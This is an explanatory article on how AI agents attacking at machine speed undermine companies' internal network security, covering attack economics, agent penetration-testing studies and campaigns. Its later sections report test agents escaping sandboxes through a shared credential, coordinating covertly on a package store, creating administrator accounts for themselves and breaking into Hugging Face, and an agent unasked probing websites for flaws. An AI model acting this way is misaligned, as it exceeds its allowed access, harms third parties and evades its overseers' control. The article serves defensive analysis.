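# How AI agents that attack at machine speed undermine internal company security

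## How companies protect their internal networks, and what that protection assumes

Internal network security protects the network of systems and services that a company intends only its own staff and software to reach, as opposed to the website and apps it offers the public. For decades, most companies have guarded the border of that network closely and the systems behind it much less. They adopted this approach when they expected attackers to be people, who need sleep, can do only one or two things at once and want to avoid prison.

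An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). Agents act at machine speed, meaning they make many attempts a minute without pausing for a person to decide. They can work in parallel, and when one attempt fails they can read the error and try something else. How much trouble this causes inside a company depends on what its existing security relies on, much of which is not technology.

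### A working day behind the firewall

Suppose a software company with a few hundred employees has a firewall at the border of its network. The firewall blocks any traffic to or from the internet that the company's rules do not allow. Employees at home connect through a VPN (virtual private network), an encrypted connection that puts their laptops on the office network. Behind the firewall are a wiki of notes and manuals, source code repositories, databases of customers and orders, build systems that turn source code into running products, and dozens of small APIs through which these systems fetch data from one another. Many of these services answer any request that comes from inside the network, and some have no login page.

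An employee's account is the company's record of her as a user. She shows that the account is hers with a credential, which is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, key or token. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) describes how this works at Google. A central sign-on portal checks the employee's password and a second factor, such as a code from a phone, and then issues short-lived tokens, small pieces of data that go along with her requests to particular services. The services identify her by these tokens, so they may be unable to distinguish her from anyone else who holds a valid one.

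What she can do next depends on her permissions, which are the actions the company allows her account to take. Companies usually grant these by group, so that engineers can change code and the finance team can open the accounts. Ward and Beyer explain that Google ties its group lists to personnel records, so an employee's access changes when their job does. The principle of least privilege is to give each person or program only the access its task requires. Many companies apply it less carefully, and an employee of ten years may still have access to projects that everyone else has forgotten.

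Before lunch she submits a change to the code. A build system tests it and installs the result on a server without anyone logging in. The build system has a service account, an account for software, whose credential may sit in a configuration file for years. The account needs access to many systems, and because the build system runs through the night, activity at three in the morning does not look odd.

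The company's systems log who signed in, from where, and what they requested. Its public website also has a rate limit, a cap on how many requests or login attempts a system accepts in a given time, so an employee who guesses her password wrong five times there has to wait before trying again. The internal wiki has no rate limit because only employees use it, and the worst its administrators expected from them was a badly written script.

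### Why the inside stayed soft

Companies have protected the edge of their networks better than the inside for about as long as they have had internet connections. Cheswick (1990), in *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway*, described AT&T's network as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". A sweep of 1,300 machines inside Bell Labs, the company's research arm, had found that more than 300, nearly a quarter, had at least one well-known security hole. Those machines were open to anyone who could reach them, even though Bell Labs had one of the most technically able workforces in the world. Cheswick blamed the way the machines had spread. There was one on every other desk, and a researcher would install the operating system and forget about it.

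Fixing each machine costs money, and the cost grows with the number of machines. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argued in a 1994 guide that the more computers a site has, the harder it is to keep them all highly secure, and that administrators who are short of time will make mistakes and leave things out. A firewall is a single system to get right, and a site behind one does not have to repair every machine as soon as somebody discovers a new flaw.

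Cheswick described a classical trade-off between security and convenience, and said that most institutions opted for convenience. AT&T's caution slowed its file transfers. Files came through his new gateway at 17 to 44 Kb a second, though the gateway machine could manage 60 to 90 on its own connection. People inside the network removed obstacles wherever they could. The NIST guide describes users with accounts on several machines who set all of them to accept connections from their main one without a password. This saved typing, but it also let an intruder who got into the main account get into the others.

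Companies could accept this because insiders were few, and the company knew their names, paid their salaries, and could sack or sue them. Keromytis and Prevelakis write in *Designing Firewalls* that a key assumption of the firewall model is that everyone on the protected network is trustworthy. The model needs this assumption because a firewall filters only the traffic that passes through it, and traffic between two internal machines does not. A company that doubts its own people has to build and maintain more firewalls inside its network.

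This approach was reasonable. Even Ward and Beyer, who argued for abandoning the model, grant that it works well enough when all employees work in buildings the company owns.

### Five assumptions

So what protects an internal wiki with no login page? The firewall does, up to a point. Beyond that, its safety rests on assumptions about whoever might abuse it, which companies seldom write down:

1. Insiders have something to lose, and this deters them.
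2. Outsiders do not know what is inside.
3. Nobody has time to try every door.
4. Internal traffic stays within what the services can carry.
5. Defenders have hours or days to react.

Deterrence has never worked on everyone. Some employees steal, and some who are about to leave stop caring about their jobs. But these employees were rare, and each was a person who could be identified and found.

Obscurity is protection that relies on an attacker not knowing that a system or weakness exists. Security engineers tend to disparage it, but it sometimes works. In 1988, a self-copying program called the Internet worm spread across the young internet. AT&T's official gateway resisted it because the gateway ran neither of the two programs that the worm exploited. But Cheswick admits that the company also had a second, unguarded link to the outside. "We got lucky," he wrote. Only a few machines at the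 far end had information about the link, and they were off before the worm could cross. He did not intend to rely on this again, and from then on AT&T watched constantly for stray connections.

Internal protection assumes that an intruder needs a long time to search a network. Suppose a network has 2,000 machines and services, and an intruder knows 50 common mistakes to look for on each. That makes 100,000 checks. At one check a minute, a person working without sleep would need 69 days. A program running a thousand checks at once, at the same speed per check, would need an hour and forty minutes. Scanning programs have long automated the checking (AT&T was already scanning its own machines in 1990), but a person still had to interpret the results and decide what to do about them, so human working time still limited the speed of an attack.

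Capacity gets less attention than the rest because it looks like routine engineering. Engineers size an internal service for the people and programs that normally use it. If a caller sends far more requests than that, the result is denial of service, which means making a service unusable by exhausting its capacity, whether on purpose or not. In Google's design, a shared gateway in front of internal applications guards against this, and each application's owner sets the maximum traffic it will accept. Without a similar safeguard, a small internal API depends on its callers to limit their own requests.

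The time defenders have to react depends on how quickly an intruder spreads. The first system an intruder gets into, such as a salesperson's laptop, is seldom the target, so the intruder has to move to other systems inside the same network. This is called lateral movement, and the time from first access to the first such move is the breakout time. An analyst who reads the previous day's logs can still stop the intrusion at the laptop if breakout takes days, but not if it takes a minute.

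### From the boundary to zero trust

People doubted the network boundary long before AI agents existed. In 2004, a group called the Jericho Forum was publicly arguing against relying on one fixed line of defence around a large network. An intrusion at the end of 2009 made that argument much harder to ignore.

Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed that the company had detected an attack on its corporate systems in mid-December, and that the attackers had stolen intellectual property and had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. The campaign became known as Operation Aurora. Google's post contains little detail about how the intruders moved through its network. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers stole Google password program* summarizes an account that people involved in the investigation gave the *New York Times*. According to that account, an employee in China clicked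 a link in an instant message and opened a page that infected the computer. From that computer the attackers reached the machines of software developers at Google's headquarters, and over two days they took the source code of Google's password system.

To get in, the attackers needed a zero-day, a software flaw that is unknown to the maker and has no fix yet. The rest of the attack seems to have been easier. George Kurtz, then chief technology officer of the security company McAfee, told a conference in March 2010 that many organisations locked up their financial systems but left their source code "broadly accessible" to anyone already inside, according to CRN's *RSA*. The openness was deliberate, because people all over the world have to be able to work on such systems at once, as CIO quotes him explaining. His colleague Dmitri Alperovitch said that the systems were wide open and that nobody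 had ever thought about securing them, SiliconANGLE reported at the time. McAfee sells security products, so these claims should be discounted somewhat, but they fit the route from one infected computer to the source code. Google called the attack highly sophisticated, while SiliconANGLE passed on a report that it could have been the work of amateurs. These accounts could both be true of different stages, since an intruder who is already inside a poorly protected network doesn't need much skill to go further.

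Google responded with BeyondCorp, a project that rebuilt its corporate network so that being inside it gave no special privileges. *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security* (Ward and Beyer) traces the project to Aurora. Google's own retrospective (2019) does not mention the intrusion and puts productivity first: staff were working from hotels and buses, the VPN was awkward to use on a phone, and contractors in the office needed only a few of the services that the office network opened to them. It lists security second, noting that infected laptops regularly turned up inside the perimeter. Probably both accounts are right, and a project of this size needed more than one reason. Google concluded, according to Ward and Beyer, that a company should treat its internal network as no safer than the public internet and build its applications accordingly. Google took several years to put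 most of the basics in place, with support from its leadership throughout.

By then the general idea was called zero trust, a name John Kindervag coined while at the research firm Forrester. It became official American guidance when NIST issued *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) as Special Publication 800-207. Rose and colleagues object that the older model gives a logged-in user access to a broad collection of resources and lets an attacker who gets past the perimeter move sideways "unhindered". They compare it to an airport, where passengers go through one security check, everyone near the gates then counts as safe, and the check can do nothing about what happens beyond it. They recommend moving the checks closer to whatever needs protecting, so that the area relying on a single check is as small as possible.

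Zero trust is a design in which being inside the network grants no access and the company's systems check every request. The name is a slight overstatement, because a zero-trust company does trust its engineer to change the code once it has established that the request comes from her, on a suitable device, and that changing code is part of her job. But it doesn't assume that a request is fine because it came from the company's network. Rose and colleagues start by assuming that an attacker is already present.

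They also expected most organisations to run a mixture of old and new, and the soft centre remains. In 2023 NSA and CISA, the American signals intelligence agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency, listed the ten most common network misconfigurations their teams had found while testing defences and responding to intrusions. The list included a lack of barriers between parts of the network, too little monitoring of internal traffic, and poor separation between user and administrator privileges. CISA (2023) noted that many large organisations have these weaknesses, including those with mature security programmes. Companies could look for them by hiring people to attack the network from the inside, but Happe and Cito (2026) observe in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* that companies don't do this regularly because it costs too much.

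### Three kinds of agent

An AI agent can end up acting inside such a network in three ways, and the difference lies in who is steering it.

The agent may belong to an intruder who gets in the usual way, by obtaining a credential or finding a flaw, and then uses the agent to attack faster than a person could.

The agent may also belong to the company itself. Companies now give agents accounts and permissions so they can write code, answer tickets or look things up, and CIO Dive reports that many did so without fully understanding the agents' flaws or planning for them. Even with no attacker involved, such an agent can take unauthorised steps to get around something that blocks its task.

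The third possibility is that an outsider is influencing the company's own agent. The agent reads web pages, emails and documents as part of its work, and it may follow instructions that the outsider has put in one of them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, or more loosely hijacking. The outsider doesn't need an account on the network because they can act through the agent's account.

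The American government makes much the same distinctions. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) separates the risk that an adversary manipulates a model from the risk that an uncompromised model does harm anyway, for instance by pursuing the wrong objective. It excludes attackers' own use of agents as a separate subject. It also lists models with planted backdoors, which in practice belong with the hijacked agents because someone outside the company arranged the behaviour.

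There is public evidence of agents going out of bounds on their own. *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems during testing before release. In another case, an agent looking for Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s ran into obstacles and began testing for security flaws to get at them, although nobody had asked it to hack anything. Many of the newly reported cases involved publicly available websites and databases, not internal networks, and Jack Cable, who co-wrote a report on some of them, called the hacks "quite limited, quite rudimentary". But even rudimentary methods could work on an internal network, where a service may not require a password.

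The cases also show that the same agent can be of a different kind for different organisations. An agent that has strayed from OpenAI's tests is an outsider's agent to the organisation whose system it enters, and it makes little difference to that organisation that no person wanted it there. The kinds can also be hard to tell apart inside a single company. A log may show the same requests from the same service account whether an intruder has stolen the credential, the agent has overstepped, or a planted document has redirected the agent. Replacing the credential shuts out an intruder who stole it but does not stop an agent that is routinely given the new one.

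## Why attacks cost less when software agents carry them out

Attacks ran at machine speed long before attackers had AI. The Morris worm spread automatically across the Internet in 1988, and network scanners are nearly as old. Speed alone has not undone internal security in the decades since. If agents added only speed, companies could reasonably treat them as one more fast program to keep outside the firewall.

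### Scripts and agents

Those older programs are scripts, or fixed lists of instructions. A script's author can include alternatives, such as a second password to try if the first fails, but only for situations the author foresaw. When the Morris worm's methods failed at AT&T's official gateway, the worm could not examine the gateway and devise another method. Modern scanners run thousands of tests but have the same limitation. Happe and Cito give the example of a scanner that lists the shared folders on a network and finds a text file of account details. The scanner does not try those details anywhere else, so a person has to read the file and work out how to use it.

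An agent can do that part too, because it reads each result, including unexpected error messages, before choosing its next command.

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes a 2026 extortion attack that Clark's employer, the security company Sysdig, believes an agent ran from beginning to end. (JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the attacker.) The agent broke into an internet-facing server through a known flaw and then attacked a second server, which held a production database. There it created an administrator account, tried to log in, and failed. Timestamps show that twelve seconds later it was testing two possible causes at once. Thirty-one seconds after the failed login, it deleted the faulty account and created it again by a different method, and the next login worked.

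The agent had made a mistake when creating the account, so a script that only retried would have failed again. Clark found that the agent adapted in this way throughout the attack. When a service replied in a format the agent had not asked for, the agent handled that format in its next request. When a reply showed that an approach could not work, the agent dropped it.

Sysdig sells software that detects attacks, so it has an interest in announcing a first of this kind. Its researchers never learned where the agent got the database password, so a person may have supplied it, and the first server seems to have been a decoy. "From beginning to end" may therefore be slightly overstated, but these doubts don't affect the timestamps. A good programmer would also have found the mistake, but is very unlikely to have done so in 31 seconds, and the attacker would have had to pay the programmer to be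 available.

### When an attack pays

Around 2010, close to two billion people used the internet, many of them without even basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to become victims in any year. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research sought an explanation in the attackers' costs. Some attacks are scalable, meaning they cost almost the same however many people they target. Once a criminal has the equipment, sending ten million phishing emails costs scarcely more than sending five million, according to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's report on a talk by Herley. Other attacks require work on each victim, so the attacker reaches far fewer people and needs them to be worth much more than average. Such people are rare. By Herley's figures, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth.

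An attack that works against one victim can lose money when the attacker tries it on everybody. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of people who use their dog's name as a password. An attacker who knows the name will occasionally get into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

Their condition for a profitable attack fits in one line:

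pV > c

Here p is the chance that an attack succeeds, V is what success is worth to the attacker, and c is the cost of attacking one target. Herley adds in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that the attacker has to average the gain over all attempts, including failures, and include in the cost finding the victim and turning access into money.

In a hypothetical attack with a 2% chance of getting company files worth $10,000 to a criminal, the expected gain is $200 before costs. On average, a skilled person who spends $5,000 worth of time on each attack loses $4,800, while a criminal who spends $50 on an agent makes $150.

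| | Human attacker | AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per target (c) | $5,000 | $50 |
| Expected gain (pV) | $200 | $200 |
| Average result | −$4,800 | +$150 |
| Chance of success needed to break even on a $10,000 target | 50% | 0.5% |
| Value needed to break even at a 2% chance | $250,000 | $2,500 |

The example assumes that the agent is as good as the person, but an agent with a quarter of the person's chance of success would still break even. The agent's attack is still not scalable in Herley's terms, because the total cost grows with every company it attacks. But that cost grows a hundred times more slowly, so any company worth between $2,500 and $250,000 is no longer protected by being unprofitable to attack.

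The attacker also has to find the companies that will pay. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* calculates how hard this is. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, he has to find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among the good targets as among the rest. Mammograms, after decades of research, are positive only about 14.5 times as often in women with cancer as in women without it. By the same calculation, the human attacker in the example needs a sign about 10,000 times as common among the good targets, and the agent needs one about 50 times as common. The agent can be wrong much more often because its attacks cost less, but it still needs a sign that is hard to find.

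Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) applied similar reasoning to language models in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They point out that attackers have had to choose between a crude attack on millions of people and a careful one on a single bank. Criminals have had to spend a large sum finding a flaw and building an attack on it before they reach the first victim, so they have concentrated on software with many users. An attack on a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one on a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Criminals and honest researchers therefore left programs with few users unexamined, and those programs probably contain many flaws that would be easy to find.

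To test this, they gave a model the source code of 200 browser extensions (small programs that add features to a web browser), each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54 as vulnerable. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed that 19 were vulnerable, three of them seriously. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, not counting the researchers' time. They concluded that criminals would not yet find this worthwhile, since even companies with millions of users paid an average of only $501 for a report of a comparable flaw.

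An internal company tool is an extreme case of software with few users. It may have only 30, and quite possibly nobody has ever examined it as an attacker would. The same inequality applies to these tools, except that the targets are systems on the network instead of companies. An intruder who has broken into a laptop would not spend a day searching an old holiday-booking system on the off chance that it holds a useful password. The search becomes worthwhile if an agent can do it for a dollar's worth of computing.

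Carlini and colleagues also argue that errors by language models are less of a problem for criminals than for other industries. Models sometimes output false information, which makes them awkward to use where mistakes are expensive, but a criminal who loses 10% of his attacks because the model reported flaws that don't exist loses only 10% of his income.

### Many attempts at once

Cheap attempts also allow an attacker to make more of them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

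1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. A hundred agents, each making one attempt a minute, would make 5,000 attempts in 50 minutes.

The formula makes attackers look stronger than they are because it assumes that attempts are independent, like rolls of a die. Suppose instead that 30% of networks contain a certain flaw, and that each attempt on one of those networks has a 1 in 300 chance of finding it. Averaged over all networks, the chance per attempt is still 0.1%. But after 5,000 attempts on each network, the attacker has got into almost exactly 30% of them, and further attempts will add almost none because the remaining networks don't have the flaw.

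Attempts also resemble one another. Copies of one model share the same training, so if the first copy overlooks something, the others are likely to overlook it too. Each attempt can also change the conditions for the next, as when a system locks an account after a few wrong passwords. Extra attempts help most in a large, varied network that has many weaknesses and no penalty for failed attempts. Many internal networks fit this description.

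### Tests on company-like networks

Happe and Cito put an AI agent inside a simulated company network and gave it two hours to attack. The network ran Active Directory, the Microsoft system many companies use to manage employee accounts. The agent took over at least one account in each of six runs, at an average cost of $23.16 per run in model fees. Happe and Cito put the average cost per account at $17.47, and compare this with the $100 to $300 an hour that security firms typically charge for a human tester. The agent achieved this with two 2024 models, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, even though about 36% of its commands were invalid.

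The six runs also show that repeating an attack can add little. They took over accounts eleven times, but only five different accounts were involved. The series cost about $139, or nearly $28 per distinct account. Happe and Cito stopped after six runs because two in a row had produced nothing new.

The target was easy because it was a practice network with deliberate weaknesses, used to train human testers. The set-up that Happe and Cito describe has five virtual Windows machines and one for the attacker, with no team defending the network.

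*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested people and AI agents on a real network of about 8,000 machines belonging to the computer science department of a large research university. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Ten professionals each received $2,000 for at least ten hours of work, and the researchers scored their findings by severity and technical difficulty. Under the same rules, the researchers tested several existing agents and their own, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other copies working in parallel.

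The better of two ARTEMIS versions came second overall, with 95 points to the winner's 111. It cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional tester's pay, so in 2025 the agent's best performance saved very little per hour. The $18 an hour in the paper's abstract is for the cheaper version, which beat five of the ten professionals and was wrong in almost half of its reports. ARTEMIS had other advantages. It sent a copy of itself to investigate each promising lead as soon as it appeared, with up to eight working at once, whereas one tester noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

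The agents and the people also missed different weaknesses. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw through a graphical web page, but ARTEMIS, which worked by typed commands, overlooked it. The professionals gave up on an old server when their browsers would not load its page, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in. A company that has had people test its network may therefore still have weaknesses that an agent would find. More copies of the same agent also won't necessarily find what the first one missed.

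Lin and colleagues state that nobody was really defending the network. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions flagged by the security systems that the staff would normally have blocked.

The newest results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full control of a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. By May it had succeeded in six of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.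 The formula for repeated attempts is more reliable here because the range is known to be solvable. At a success rate of three in ten, five fresh attempts would have given an 83% chance of at least one success. In April, AISI limited its conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" where the attacker already had access.

That limit did not last the year. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately built attack route. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Repeating the attack did not help the earlier model at any number of attempts AISI tried, whereas the newer models hardly needed to repeat it.

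Antipov (2026) reports in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest cyber range in all twelve runs, and that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The agent in the invented example costs the same, but its 2% chance of success now looks far too low for a network of this kind.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so a criminal using the public versions should do worse. The stronger controls it describes are part of the network, which is a different obstacle from staff who notice an intruder and cut it off. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which AISI consults on its ranges, urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

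### Falling model prices

These costs will soon be out of date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

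If attacks followed the same trend, the $270 search through browser extensions would cost about $21 after one year, or $7 per serious flaw. Carlini and colleagues expected a similar decline. They had found that GPT-4o mini, a small model at the time, picked passwords out of a pile of emails more accurately than the original GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of the price. In 2025 they argued mostly that costs would keep falling, so that any attack would at some point cost less than it brings in.

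Epoch's figure tracks the price of a fixed level of ability on a science test, so the trend can't be used to predict the cost of a particular attack with certainty. An attacker who always wants the best model still has to pay whatever that model costs. Attackers will probably use a cheap model for the thousands of routine checks and an expensive one where the cheap one gets stuck. Some will pay nothing for the model because, as Clark notes, criminals also run agents on stolen accounts with AI companies.

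### The PaperCut campaign

In September 2026 the security company GreyNoise described a campaign that shows where the savings arise. The campaign targeted PaperCut, a program for managing an organisation's printers that usually runs on a server inside the network and connects to the system that manages everyone's accounts. PaperCut's maker warned of security flaws on 27 August. Four days later an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, created an empty workspace and set agents to work on the flaws, using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Just under four hours later, the agents had developed an attack, practised it on a small imitation company network, and broken into a real organisation in Australia.

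By then, the attacker had spent an afternoon compromising one victim. The next morning, hundreds of agents launched the full campaign and broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. They reached 78 in the first hour and a total of 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

An attack has a fixed cost, F, which the attacker incurs once, and a marginal cost, m, which he incurs for each victim. With n victims, the average cost per victim is F/n + m. Four hours of preparation, spread over 395 organisations, comes to about 36 seconds each. Even if we count everything up to the campaign's launch, which took nearly 18 hours, the figure is less than three minutes each. With so many victims, F/n is small, so the average cost is close to the marginal cost.

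The 26 seconds may be the least new part of this attack, because once somebody has a working attack, a script can run it against a long list of servers, and criminals have done this for decades. The agents probably did more to reduce the fixed cost of turning a warning about a flaw into a working attack. That work takes skill, and companies have counted on having some time to install the fix between the warning and the first attacks. Here they had four days, and the attacker used less than one afternoon of that time.

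A script soon runs out of instructions when it tries to move from the print server to the rest of the network, because every network is arranged differently. An agent ought to be worth its cost at this stage. GreyNoise counted 440 compromised servers. The agents collected credentials from 280 of them and deeper secrets of the operating system or the network from 147. They gained full control of the network's accounts in only 12 of the 395 organisations, or 3%.

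The attacker did not follow up on all of the victims, so this is not a 97% failure rate. GreyNoise attributes delays of several days to the attacker's inaction. Where the agents gained full control, they took between 5 and 144 minutes. A web firewall kept them out in at least one case, and some of the other networks may well have had effective defenses too. But an attacker with 395 footholds and a few agents to supervise also has limited attention, and some victims may have been spared only because the attacker never got to them.

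### Costs that do not fall

GreyNoise also could not tell how this attacker meant to make money, whether by stealing data, demanding a ransom, or passing the access on to other criminals. An agent can greatly lower the cost of getting in without helping much with what comes afterwards.

Herley points out in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen bank password needs an accomplice, often an unwitting one, to receive the money and send it on by some irreversible means. Each accomplice can receive only one or two transfers before the bank starts cancelling them. A shortage of accomplices therefore limits thieves much more than any shortage of passwords, which would explain why stolen passwords reportedly sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. Using agents to steal ten times as many passwords would not relieve the shortage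 of accomplices.

He was writing mostly about ordinary people's accounts, and a company with its systems down will pay much more than a person who has lost some photographs. Collecting payment has also become easier, because no bank can reverse a Bitcoin transfer. But the attacker still has to run the extortion competently, and the JADEPUFFER agent failed to. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It had displayed the decryption key once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The payment address in the note is also the one Bitcoin's documentation uses as an example. Clark could not establish whether the attacker controlled that address or the model had reproduced it from its training data. If the model had reproduced it, any ransom would have gone to someone else. Extortion depends on victims believing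 that payment works, so an attacker who runs many agents like this one will find fewer victims willing to pay.

Carlini and colleagues expect models to help with extortion as well. They had a model read half a million emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and without any hints it found that one employee was having an affair with a colleague. A criminal could use that for blackmail. Reading all the emails with a model good enough to notice the affair cost several thousand dollars, which is too much to spend on a random company, though the price will have dropped since. The cost of finding something to threaten people with will probably fall, but the criminal will still have to collect the money, keep it and avoid prison.

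Agents can even make the last of these harder. The PaperCut attacker had given the agents a list of 28 countries to leave alone, starting with Russia and China, presumably to avoid trouble with the authorities there. By GreyNoise's count, 20 of the 440 compromised servers were in countries on the list, including one in China and one in Kazakhstan. GreyNoise doesn't know why the agents attacked them.

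These limits apply only to attackers who want to make a profit. A foreign intelligence service may want one company's designs badly enough that an attack was worth the cost even when people had to carry it out, and for such an attacker cheap agents mainly mean more targets at a time. The limits also don't apply to a company's own agent that meets a locked system in the middle of a task and starts looking for a way around it. That agent isn't trying to make money or choosing a victim, and the company pays for every attempt.

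## Trust in employees when the insider is a software agent

Most employees could damage their company's internal systems at any time, but very few try. Many are loyal, or at least think it wrong to steal from an employer. They could also lose their jobs or go to prison. Most would not know how to get past even a weak login page, and the few who would don't want to spend their free time testing thousands of entry points on a network.

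### What holds an employee back

In *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated crime as a choice under risk. A would-be offender compares the expected gain with the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. This fits the condition for a profitable attack, pV > c, with the insider's costs written out:

pV > e + m + qL

As before, p is the chance that the attack succeeds and V is the value of success. The effort is e, and m is how much the employee dislikes carrying out an attack. The chance that the company catches her is q, and L is what she loses if it does. Limited skill lowers p, tedium raises e, and loyalty raises m, though nobody can measure loyalty precisely.

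Suppose an engineer could sell the customer database for $50,000 and has an even chance of getting it out. Her expected gain is $25,000. If the company catches one thief in ten, and getting caught would cost her $1.5 million in lost earnings and legal trouble, her expected penalty is $150,000, or six times the gain, even ignoring effort and conscience. Because she has so much to lose, even mediocre monitoring can deter her. Her expected gain would exceed the expected penalty only if the chance of detection fell below about 1.7%.

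Some employees still abuse their access. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found insiders involved in 35% of the breaches it studied. Verizon classed 73% of those insider breaches as errors, such as sending a file to the wrong person, so at most about 9% of all the breaches were deliberate acts by insiders. The figures are a few years old and include only detected breaches, so they may miss careful insiders. Trusting employees has worked tolerably well, though it has allowed a steady number of thefts and far more mistakes.

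### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report has the fullest account of what they accessed.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet, but it could fetch software from an internal package store. For convenience, OpenAI had given many of the agents the same credential for the store. The agents were supposed to work separately, but since May some had been using the store to leave one another notes. They didn't need to hack anything to do this, because the shared credential already allowed it.

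On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not reach. After looking for a solution for a long time, the agent tried to break into the package store and failed. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym broke in and gained administrator access, which they used until their traffic caused an outage of the store in early July. OpenAI closed that route, removed the shared credential from new workloads and resumed testing on 7 July.

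Agents were on the public internet by the next day. They found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and from 11 to 13 July they gained access to more and more of the company's production systems. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets, took full control of at least one of the machines those workers run on, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster, a group of machines that a company manages as one. They went from a single worker to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

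Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system whose owner the company could not identify. The company said the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but that it had found no tampering with public models. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents. It had seen earlier alerts but had not stopped the tests for long. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model had gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created for themselves.

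Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the board. An employee with an impossible assignment complains to her manager or quietly drops it, but OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be persistent, and it rarely gave up.

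This is probably a poor forecast for an ordinary office. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests to find out the most its models could do. An internal prototype that it never meant to release accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with another research organisation, Redwood Research. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by as much as a factor of 100.

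SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written while OpenAI was still investigating, made a similar point about the missing safeguards. It also advised readers to treat the story as marketing until someone independent had corroborated it, because "our model escaped" is flattering for an AI company to admit. That advice was sensible at the time, but METR has since read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, with a lot of help from AI, and the transcripts support the main story. The hundredfold reduction is still OpenAI's own preliminary figure. It also depends on OpenAI's instructions and software, so a company that builds its own agents on the same model has to supply something equivalent.

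### What an agent has to lose

An agent has no salary, reputation or liberty to lose, so most of L disappears. The closest it comes to a penalty is failing its task or having its run cut short, and in July neither deterred agents much. METR found agents volunteering for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. Some already expected to fail because they had seen an answer they thought would disqualify them. One wrote in its reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A company would worry about an employee who reasoned this way, and would probably revoke her access the day she resigned.

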